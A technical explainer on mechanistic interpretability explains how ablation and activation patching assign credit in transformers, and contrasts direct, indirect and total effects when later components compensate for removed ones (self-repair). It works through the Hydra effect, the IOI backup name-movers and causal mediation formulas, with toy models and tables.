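# Direct and total effects, and how circuit tests assign credit when language models repair themselves

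## What does it mean to remove part of a language model, and what is self-repair?

Self-repair occurs when researchers remove one part of a language model and later parts change in a way that makes up for some of what the removed part contributed. The model's output then gets worse by less than the size of that contribution would suggest. Self-repair matters mainly in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does through the computations of its individual parts. A standard way to find out what a part does is to remove it and measure how much worse the output gets.

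### How a transformer adds up its answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads that work in parallel, each carrying information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text to the current position. The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small neural network that processes each position separately.

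Neither half overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum at a given position is the residual stream. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*,

$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

where $z^l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^l$ is the output of that layer's attention heads and $m^l$ is the output of its MLP.

The attention term can be split further, into one vector for each head. The usual formula stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own matrix and adding the products, so each head's contribution to the residual stream can be considered separately from those of the other heads. The same paper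 describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Heads and MLPs "read" from it by a linear projection and "write" to it by addition, and what one of them writes stays available to all later ones unless something downstream cancels it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" to mean anything that adds its output to this sum, whether a single neuron, a head or a whole layer.

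Two steps turn the final sum into a prediction. A normalisation (LayerNorm or its simpler relative RMSNorm) divides the vector by a measure of its own size. The unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then multiplies the result and so gives every token a score, its logit. A last function, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities. Writing $C_i$ for the output of component $i$, and counting the initial token vector as a component too,

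$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \text{Norm}\Big(\sum_i C_i\Big).$$

Because the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum with one term for every component (plus a constant in some models) if we hold the divisor in the normalisation fixed. A researcher can then read off how much a particular head raises "Mary" relative to "John". But the divisor depends on the whole stream, so removing one component rescales the contributions of all the others.

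### What goes in a component's place

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and letting the model continue running. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. The later layers will read some vector from the stream regardless, so the experimenter has to choose which one.

Zero ablation sets the output to zero. This is the simplest method, but the choice of zero is arbitrary. A head's average output may be far from zero, and later components may depend on that average as a constant offset. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges this problem but still uses zero ablation, and repeats its main experiments with another method as a check.

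Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one different prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) observes that both methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep whatever is constant. If every prompt is an English sentence about two people, a mean-ablated head still supplies what it always supplies for such sentences, and only the particular names are lost. Experimenters usually want this, but it makes the result depend on the set of prompts. Resampling also has the advantage of inserting a vector that the model actually produces, but its results are noisier. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts. On average, these brought the ablated layer's own contribution close to zero, but the effect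 varied considerably from one replacement to the next.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) require that the replacement for a component's output carry no information about the current input, as is true of zero, mean and resampling ablation. They distinguish the harm a replacement does by deleting information that later components needed from the harm it may do by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. For example, if a head's output is replaced with one from a sentence about Alice, the head fails to supply "Mary" and also writes "Alice" into the stream. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that damages the model least. On a task described below, the damage under this "optimal" constant was, for the median component, 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under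 mean ablation. They conclude that most of what the usual methods measure is spoofing. Their constant has an advantage because they fit it on the task itself, so it can supply whatever the task's prompts have in common. But the mean has much the same advantage and still does about three times the harm. A single component's removal score therefore depends heavily on the replacement, even before self-repair is considered.

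Resample ablation is one case of a more general technique, activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the procedure for a question about factual recall:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one MLP layer, say, with the saved one.
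3. See how far the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" have moved, and repeat for every other layer.

The pair of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would pick out the components that track the language of the sentence and might not affect how the model recalls the city. Replacing an activation in a normal run with one from an altered prompt, which is called resample ablation, tests whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour. Copying an activation from the normal run into the altered one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour.

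### Circuits and the indirect object task

Researchers use these interventions to look for circuits. One can draw a transformer as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output feeds another's input. A circuit is a part of this graph said to carry out a particular task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 32,491 edges. According to the paper, many studies patch edges one by one and keep those whose patching changes the output by more than a threshold. To check the resulting circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see whether the model still performs the task.

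The first report of self-repair came out of an attempt to draw such a circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated sentences of this form from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main score was the margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. (A margin of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.)

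A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 heads, and its main groups correspond to these steps. Each head draws on earlier positions using a set of weights called its attention. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to turn the attention of the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

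The three name-movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. On average they place 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy names, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position, multiplied it by the head's own matrices and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was in more than 95% of cases for each name-mover, against fewer than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the right name, but their output lowers its logit and so reduces the margin. Wang and colleagues call them negative name-movers and speculate that they limit the loss from confident mistakes.

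### The backup name-movers

Each kind of head in the circuit had several copies, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers at once to check that they had not missed any. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. The margin fell by 5%, far less than one would expect from removing the heads that write the answer.

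When Wang and colleagues measured again which heads were moving the logits, heads that had made a slight positive contribution before had become the main contributors. They set a threshold of 2% of the margin, kept the eight heads above it that had no other role in the circuit, and named them backup name-movers. Four of these (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like the original name-movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the subject, and one writes negatively. The negative name-movers also wrote less strongly against "Mary" than before, and 10.7 had begun to favour her. The margin therefore held up partly because some heads contributed more to it and partly because others opposed it less.

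*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures one of the eight heads, 10.6. This head contributes 0.07 to the margin in the intact model and 0.21 once the three name-movers are removed. Yet in the intact model it already places 0.29 of its attention on the right name.

Wang and colleagues guessed that models develop such spares because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so might favour a model that can do without any one of them. Dropout cannot be the only cause, because McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. When they ablated one attention layer on prompts that call for a fact, a later attention layer contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Dropout may still have played a part in GPT-2.

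*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds repair in other models too, from the Pythia, OPT and Llama families. In Pythia-410M, it removes ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) one after another. As more are removed, the backups respond more strongly, and the heads that had been writing against the retrieved word almost stop doing so.

Self-repair complicates measuring a component's importance by removing it. If the output drops only slightly, the component may do little, or it may do a lot while other components compensate for its absence. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, although ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is self-repair. A ranking by removal would place this head below one that adds 0.3 and has no backup.

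The same problem affects activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-specialists, gives the natural inference that if the output does not change, the relevant information was somewhere else. That inference is safe only if nothing downstream offsets the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda think the practical harm is limited, since backups usually restore only part of the loss and an important component still has a noticeable effect. For the three name-movers, that effect was 5% of the margin, and a researcher who did not already know what those heads do could easily have missed it.

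### A model with two components

A made-up model with two components is small enough to check by hand. Its output $Y$, which one can think of as a margin, is the sum of what the components write: $Y = A + B$. In the intact model $A$ is 3. The second component, $B$, is a backup, and its output depends on $A$:

$$B = \max(0,\ 2.4 - A).$$

When $A$ writes less than 2.4, $B$ writes the difference, and otherwise $B$ writes nothing. We remove a component by setting its output to zero. Removing only $A$ makes $B$'s output rise to 2.4, while removing both makes their combined output zero.

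| Removed | $A$ | $B$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $A$ | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| $B$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

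## How do a component's direct and total effects differ?

In the two-component model, $A$ writes 3, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.6. The 3 is $A$'s direct effect, which is how much the output falls when $A$ is removed and $B$ is held at its value in the intact model. The 0.6 is $A$'s total effect, which is how much the output falls when $B$ can change in response. The distinction comes from the study of causes that affect an outcome in more than one way. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the classic example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots). The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy makes thrombosis more likely. A trial that compares women on the pill with women off it might therefore find little difference, even if the pill's action on the blood is harmful.

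### Mediation analysis

Pregnancy is a mediator here, a variable on a route from the cause to the outcome. Social scientists used to separate the effects along such routes with linear equations, in which every link has one fixed coefficient. In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland analysed direct effects without assuming linearity, and Pearl later expressed direct and indirect effects using causal graphs.

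Write $X$ for the cause, $M$ for the mediator and $Y$ for the outcome. The expression $do(X=x)$ means that someone sets $X$ to $x$ from outside, whatever value it would otherwise have had. The reference value, say "no treatment", is $x^*$. The value that the mediator takes of its own accord under $do(X=x)$ is $M_x$. When $X$ changes from $x^*$ to $x$, there are four effects to distinguish:

$$
\begin{aligned}
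\text{total effect} &= Y(do(X=x)) - Y(do(X=x^*))\\
\text{controlled direct effect} &= Y(do(X=x, M=m)) - Y(do(X=x^*, M=m))\\
\text{natural direct effect} &= Y(do(X=x, M=M_{x^*})) - Y(do(X=x^*))\\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= Y(do(X=x^*, M=M_x)) - Y(do(X=x^*))
\end{aligned}
$$

Pearl explains direct, indirect and total effects using a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. The aspirin also affects the disease the drug is meant to treat. The total effect compares treated and untreated patients when all of them can take as much aspirin as they like. For the controlled direct effect, a doctor prescribes the same dose of aspirin, $m$, in both conditions. For the natural direct effect, each patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For the natural indirect effect, each patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin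 as they would have taken with it.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the natural indirect effect is also zero. Yet the total effect is a full recovery, because the treated patient takes both. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from $x$ back to $x^*$. In a linear model, the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

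The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect if the mediator's influence on $Y$ does not depend on $X$, even when the model is not linear. The two-component model meets this condition because its output is $A + B$, although $B$ responds nonlinearly to $A$.

Robins and Greenland also noted, as Pearl repeats, that natural direct effects are hard to measure in practice. An experimenter has to know how much aspirin a patient would take without the drug, then give that same patient the drug with that amount of aspirin. This means testing one person under two conditions, which is rarely possible.

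### From patients to language models

These effects are easy to measure in a neural network because one can run the same sentence under any combination of interventions and compare the results, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They used this to study gender bias, mainly in GPT-2 models. For one prompt, "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she" and got about 0.14 (3.1% against 22.4%). When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They define the total effect of the edit as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

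A neuron or an attention head takes the place of the aspirin. To get the direct effect, Vig and colleagues edited the word but held the neuron at its value for the original sentence. To get the indirect effect, they kept the original sentence but set the neuron to the value it has when the word is edited.

In this set-up, the cause is the prompt and the component is the mediator. McGrath and colleagues, whose Hydra effect concerns whole layers, instead treat the component's own output as the cause and the components after it as the mediators. The same experiment can therefore have two names. If a researcher overwrites a head's output with its value from an altered prompt and records the loss, the result is an indirect effect in the first set-up, because it is the part of the prompt's influence that runs through the head. In the second, it is the head's total effect, because it includes everything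 that follows from changing the head. The 0.6 for $A$ is a total effect in the second sense.

### Deriving both effects for a transformer

Ablation changes a component from its intact value to a replacement, so Pearl's differences are negative when the component was helpful. Subtracting the ablated result from the intact result reverses the sign.

McGrath and colleagues show that ablation measures a total effect. The definition of a total effect compares two interventions, one that sets the component to its replacement value and one that sets it to its intact value. The second intervention changes nothing, since the component already has that value, so the definition compares the ablated run with the ordinary run, with all later components free to respond.

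For the direct effect, recall that a logit is a sum over components once the normalisation's divisor, $\sigma$, is fixed. If $C_i$ is the output of component $i$ at the last token position and $w$ is the unembedding row for the correct token, multiplied by the normalisation's learned weights, then, leaving out constants,

$$\text{logit} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i C_i \cdot w .$$

Now replace the output of component $k$ with $\tilde C_k$ and hold every other component, and $\sigma$, at its intact value. All the other terms cancel when we subtract, which leaves

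$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{(C_k - \tilde C_k)\cdot w}{\sigma}.$$

Under zero ablation, $\tilde C_k$ is zero, so the direct effect is $C_k \cdot w/\sigma$, which is the component's output read through the unembedding with the divisor held fixed. A researcher can calculate it for every component from one run without ablation. Resample ablation introduces a second term for the replacement output's own contribution to the token's logit. McGrath and colleagues consider this term negligible if the replacement prompts are well chosen. For the margin between two competing tokens, $w$ is the difference between their unembedding vectors.

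If the later components may respond, each of them changes from $C_i$ to some $C'_i$, and the loss becomes

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{(C_k - \tilde C_k)\cdot w}{\sigma} + \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{i>k} (C_i - C'_i)\cdot w ,$$

again with $\sigma$ frozen. The sum on the right is the indirect effect. It is negative when the later components write more towards the answer after the ablation than before, and its size is then the compensatory effect. McGrath and colleagues measure compensation in this way, by adding up the changes in what the downstream layers write.

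Many components have no direct effect. The prediction comes from the stream at the last position, so a head that writes at an earlier position can influence it only through later attention heads that move the information to the last position. The duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit, for example, write at the second "John", so their total effect is larger than their direct effect, the opposite of what self-repair produces.

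### A backup and an eraser

In the two-component model, we can find all three effects by setting $A$ and $B$ separately. The same procedure works for Rushing and Nanda's illustration of erasure, in which a second component writes −0.7 times whatever the first one wrote. We call this eraser $E$, so $E = -0.7A$. When $A = 3$, the eraser writes −2.1 and the intact output is 0.9.

| Run | $Y$ with backup $B$ | Loss | $Y$ with eraser $E$ | Loss |
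|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 3 + 0 = 3 | | 3 − 2.1 = 0.9 | |
| $A$ removed, other component held (direct) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 | 0 − 2.1 = −2.1 | 3 |
| $A$ kept, other component set as if $A$ were gone (indirect) | 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 | −2.4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | −2.1 |
| $A$ removed, other component free (total) | 0 + 2.4 = 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.9 |

In both models the direct and indirect effects add up to the total (3 − 2.4 = 0.6 with the backup and 3 − 2.1 = 0.9 with the eraser). Both fit the definition of self-repair, but only the backup helps preserve the output. Without $A$, the model with the backup keeps 80% of its output, while the model with the eraser keeps none. $A$'s total effect in the model with the eraser is small only because the eraser cancels most of $A$'s contribution when the model is intact.

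McGrath and colleagues describe the limiting cases of erasure and backup. A perfect eraser writes exactly $-A$, while a perfect backup writes nothing until $A$ changes and then supplies the full amount. Removing $A$ has a total effect of zero in both cases, but the output stays at 0 with the eraser and at its full value with the backup. Measuring the total effect, even together with the direct effect, cannot distinguish the two cases.

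McGrath and colleagues' formula for the indirect effect keeps the component at its intact value, as Pearl's does, but sets the mediators to the values they have on another prompt. Pearl's formula uses the values the mediators would have on the same prompt if only the component had changed. Suppose the other prompt contains no names, so $A$ writes nothing there and $B$, with nothing to copy, writes nothing either. The indirect effect of $A$ is then 3 − 3 = 0 on McGrath and colleagues' formula and −2.4 on Pearl's, and with the value of 0 the direct and indirect effects no longer add up to 0.6. McGrath and colleagues' measurements of compensation do not have this problem, because they use the downstream changes that the ablation produces on the original prompt.

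### Why single removals do not add up

In the two-component model, removing $A$ alone has an effect of 0.6 and removing $B$ alone has an effect of 0, but removing both has an effect of 3. The difference of 2.4 between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects is an interaction. It also appears as a change in each component's effect when the other has already been removed. $B$'s effect rises from 0 to 2.4 without $A$, and $A$'s rises from 0.6 to 3 without $B$.

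Under zero ablation, the interaction equals the compensatory effect in any two-component model whose output is a plain sum. Let $D(A)$ be what the second component writes in the intact model and $D(0)$ what it writes when $A$ is removed. Removing $A$ lowers the output by $A + D(A) - D(0)$, removing the second component lowers it by $D(A)$, and removing both lowers it by $A + D(A)$. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves $D(0) - D(A)$, the amount by which the second component changes in response to removing $A$. For the eraser this is 0 − (−2.1) = 2.1, so a positive interaction occurs with erasers as well as backups. Removing only the second component does distinguish the two in this example, since removing the backup $B$ changes nothing and removing the eraser $E$ raises the output by 2.1.

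Interactions can also be negative. If one component only passes a signal to a second component, which turns it into 3 units of output, then removing either one lowers the output by 3, and so does removing both. The single effects add up to 6, so the interaction is −3.

Real models have both positive and negative interactions between components. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is above 32. They measured the average logit of the later year endings minus the average logit of the others. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered this score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. MLP 0 had negative interactions with each of the next three MLPs, as one would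 expect if they depend on its output. On the IOI task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three name-movers and the eight backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each one individually.

### Interaction terms in activation patching

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that an interaction can also enter the patching score of a single component. Here the prompt is the cause again and the component is the mediator. Let $a$ be the original prompt and $a'$ the altered one, and let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the output on the original prompt when component $M$ has its value from the altered one. The two directions of patching then give two scores for $M$:

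$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{removing it (noising)} &= Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))\\
\text{restoring it (denoising)} &= Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')
\end{aligned}
$$

They call the first the natural indirect effect and the second the pure indirect effect, a usage that goes back to Robins and Greenland. (Pearl's natural indirect effect, with $a'$ as the reference, is their pure one.) The difference between the two is the interaction term:

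$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

The interaction term, INT, measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. The total effect of changing the prompt is the sum of the pure indirect effect, the prompt's effect along routes that bypass the component, and INT.

A backup can produce such a term. On the prompt without names, neither $A$ nor $B$ writes anything, so the output is 0. Restoring $A$ to 3 there raises the output by 3. Removing $A$ on the original prompt lowers the output by only 0.6, because $B$ makes up for most of the loss. INT is therefore 0.6 − 3 = −2.4.

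A further result gives the size of the term. The output is some function of the residual stream to which the component writes. If that function is smooth, then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B ,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that reaches the stream without passing through the component, and $\bar H$ is the function's average matrix of second derivatives, a measure of its curvature. INT disappears if either change is zero or if the rest of the model is linear over the relevant range. It tends to be small when the two prompts are nearly alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to explain why Vig and colleagues, who swapped single words, could find that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total.

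Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each head and by the effect of restoring it. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 on a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On IOI with three unrelated names in the altered prompt, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. On a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues, it was only 0.60. Interactions too small to noticeably change the summed effects can therefore still change the ranks of many heads.

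Their IOI results, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts, show the consequences for individual heads. The numbers below are changes in the margin.

| Head | Role | Restoring it | Removing it | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name-mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | name-mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 10.0 | name-mover | 0.82 | 0.38 | −0.44 |
| 10.10 | backup name-mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
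| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | induction (helps detect the repeated name) | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | negative name-mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Head 9.9 has almost the same pattern as $A$, but removing head 9.6 raises the margin. Ranking by removal puts head 9.6 142nd of the 144 heads, while ranking by restoration puts it second. Restoration also misses some heads, however. It ranks head 8.6 133rd, although removal ranks it first. The altered prompts have no repeated name, so the heads that detect and use the repetition have little effect when a researcher restores only one of them.

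INT reflects compensation only to the extent that the compensation depends on the prompt, so a negative INT does not give the amount of self-repair. The eraser $E$ responds to $A$ in the same way on every prompt, so restoring $A$ raises the output by 0.9 and removing it lowers the output by 0.9. INT is therefore zero, although compensation amounts to 2.1. The pure indirect effect thus also differs from a direct effect, because it includes the responses of later components on the altered prompt.

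A negative INT does not identify a backup either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative INT in all four of the backup heads that behave like name-movers. If these heads were stand-ins, removing the three name-movers should make each of them matter more. But the effect of removing 10.10, 10.1 or 9.0 changed by at most 0.02. There is a structural reason for this in 9.0, which is in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9 and comes before 10.0, so it never receives any name-mover's output. Other heads did respond. The effect of removing 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

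These figures do not directly contradict Wang and colleagues, who selected the backups by their direct effects after a mean ablation, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared total effects under resampling. A head's direct effect on the answer can grow without its total effect growing, if later components offset the increase.

### What counts as direct

An effect is direct only relative to a list of mediators. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) discusses a case where a treatment's "direct" effect bypasses the chosen mediator but still passes through another variable.

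The same thing happens in a transformer when a researcher groups its parts differently. Suppose $A$ is an attention layer and the eraser $E$ is the MLP that follows it. If the two count as separate components, the direct effect of $A$ is 3. If the researcher treats them as one component, that component writes 0.9 and nothing comes after it, so its direct and total effects are both 0.9.

A component's direct effect depends just as much on what is frozen. When Wang and colleagues measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they hold the other attention heads at their intact values but recompute the MLPs and the normalisation, so their direct effect includes the MLPs' response to the head. If $E$ is an MLP, $A$ has a direct effect of 0.9 by their method and 3 by McGrath and colleagues' method.

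Even the divisor in the final normalisation can make a large difference. Rushing and Nanda consider a head in the last layer with no attention head or MLP after it, so that only the normalisation can respond. Let $d$ be the head's direct effect with the divisor frozen, and suppose the replacement itself writes nothing towards the token. If ablation changes the divisor from $S$ to $S'$, the loss in the logit is

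$$\frac{S}{S'}\,d - \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit}.$$

If a component has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 15, and ablating it shrinks the divisor so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21. This is less than half of the direct effect, because the smaller divisor magnifies what the other components wrote. Rushing and Nanda freeze the divisor when they calculate direct effects, so they count the difference as self-repair. Someone who treated the normalisation as part of the output would call 0.21 the direct effect and find no repair.

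Path patching makes these choices explicit. Wang and colleagues introduced it for effects of one attention head on others, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised it to any set of paths through a network. They rewrite the network so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that add their outputs to the stream, the result is

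$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

If all four copies are the same prompt, this is the original network. A researcher can instead give the altered prompt to some copies and the original to the rest. With $A$ as $f_0$, $B$ as $f_1$ and the prompt without names as the altered one, each effect corresponds to a particular choice:

- Altering $x_1$ removes what $A$ writes to the output itself and gives the direct effect, 3.
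- Altering $x_3$ removes what $B$ receives from $A$ and gives Pearl's indirect effect, −2.4.
- Altering both removes $A$ altogether and gives the total effect, 0.6.
- Altering $x_2$ and $x_3$ also deprives $B$ of the original prompt, and gives the indirect effect as McGrath and colleagues define it, 0.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their procedure is the deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect, which is the effect of a cause along a chosen set of paths while the other paths carry their reference values.

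The number of paths doubles with each attention layer or MLP, because a signal can pass through it or go around it. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, so it has $2^{24}$ paths, or about 17 million, even without distinguishing heads or token positions. In practice, researchers have to treat large groups of paths alike, as Wang and colleagues do when they let a head's influence pass through any later MLP.

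## How far apart are the two effects in trained models?

In trained models, removing a component often lowers the output by much less than its direct effect, but sometimes by much more. McGrath and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of every layer in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball.

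### Whole layers on factual prompts

For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues tracked the logit of the model's most likely token, relative to the average logit across the vocabulary. They measured each attention and MLP layer's direct effect in the intact run, then resample-ablated that layer at the last token position to measure its total effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and outside the late layers the two were poorly correlated. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer deletes its output and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

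To find out why, they measured what every later layer wrote towards the same token after the ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 wrote considerably more towards the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLPs had been writing against the answer, and they now did so less. McGrath and colleagues add up these changes to get the compensatory effect of ablating attention layer $k$:

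$$\text{CE}(a^k) = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L}\big[D'(a^l) - D(a^l)\big] + \sum_{l=k}^{L}\big[D'(m^l) - D(m^l)\big].$$

Here $D$ is what a layer writes towards the token in the intact model, and $D'$ is what it writes after the ablation. The second sum starts at $k$ because the MLP in each layer comes after the attention heads. In the two-component model, the only term in the sum is $B$'s change from 0 to 2.4.

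For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues then fitted a line relating the compensatory effect to the direct effect across all prompts. The slope is roughly the share of the layer's direct effect that later layers make up, and the variance explained indicates how consistent that share is across prompts. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation was typically incomplete. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer with a direct effect of 3 on the answer's logit would lower the logit by about 0.9.

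These figures combine backup and erasure. After ablations in early layers, much of the response came from changes in later attention layers, but by layer 22 the MLPs contributed more. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs erasing less. McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% to the Hydra effect, but very little of the response at that layer comes from other attention layers taking over. The eraser $E$ would also give a slope of exactly 0.7, so restoring 70% of the loss does not mean that 70% of the answer's logit survives.

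Strong compensation can also weaken the correlation between the two effects when the fraction restored varies from prompt to prompt. If later layers restored exactly 70% on every prompt, the total effect would always be 0.3 times the direct effect, and the correlation would be perfect. But suppose a layer's direct effect is 3 on one prompt and 2 on another, and later layers restore 80% of the first and 60% of the second. The total effects are then 0.6 and 0.8, so the prompt with the larger direct effect has the smaller total effect.

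The effect of ablating very late layers is almost all direct, because few layers come after them to respond. Ablating early layers has a large total effect but almost no direct effect.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads while models processed ordinary text. For Pythia-1B they used 1 million tokens from The Pile, the model's own training data, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text from the same source. They tracked the logit of the token that actually came next, whether or not the model favoured it. Their measure is

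$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where both differences are ablated minus intact and DE is the head's direct effect. For their example of a head that writes 0.5 and costs only 0.2 when removed, this gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Counted as losses, it is the direct effect minus the total effect.

Their measure also counts the rescaling by the final normalisation, which McGrath and colleagues' sum over layers leaves out. This rescaling is the only possible source of repair in the last layer of Pythia-1B, because the heads and the MLP there work in parallel, yet some heads in that layer still show repair.

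Most heads have a substantial direct effect on only a few tokens, so when Rushing and Nanda compared models, they kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair, though the amount varied considerably between heads. The averages cover only these tokens, and self-repair on the other 98% could be quite different.

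Repair was usually incomplete, so removing a repaired head still caused a small but noticeable loss. Rushing and Nanda found no fixed percentage of repair that applied to all late heads, and even for one head the amount varied widely between tokens. When they plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each, heads 22.11 and 20.6 were repaired on average, but individual tokens were widely scattered. Head 20.14 often had a large direct effect, but the loss from removing it was not clearly related to that effect. Rushing and Nanda take this as a sign that some heads may be almost fully repaired.

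On some tokens, the repair was larger than the direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and later components add an extra 0.6 when the head is ablated, the logit rises by 0.1. Ablation then improves the prediction, and a test based on total effects would count the head as harmful.

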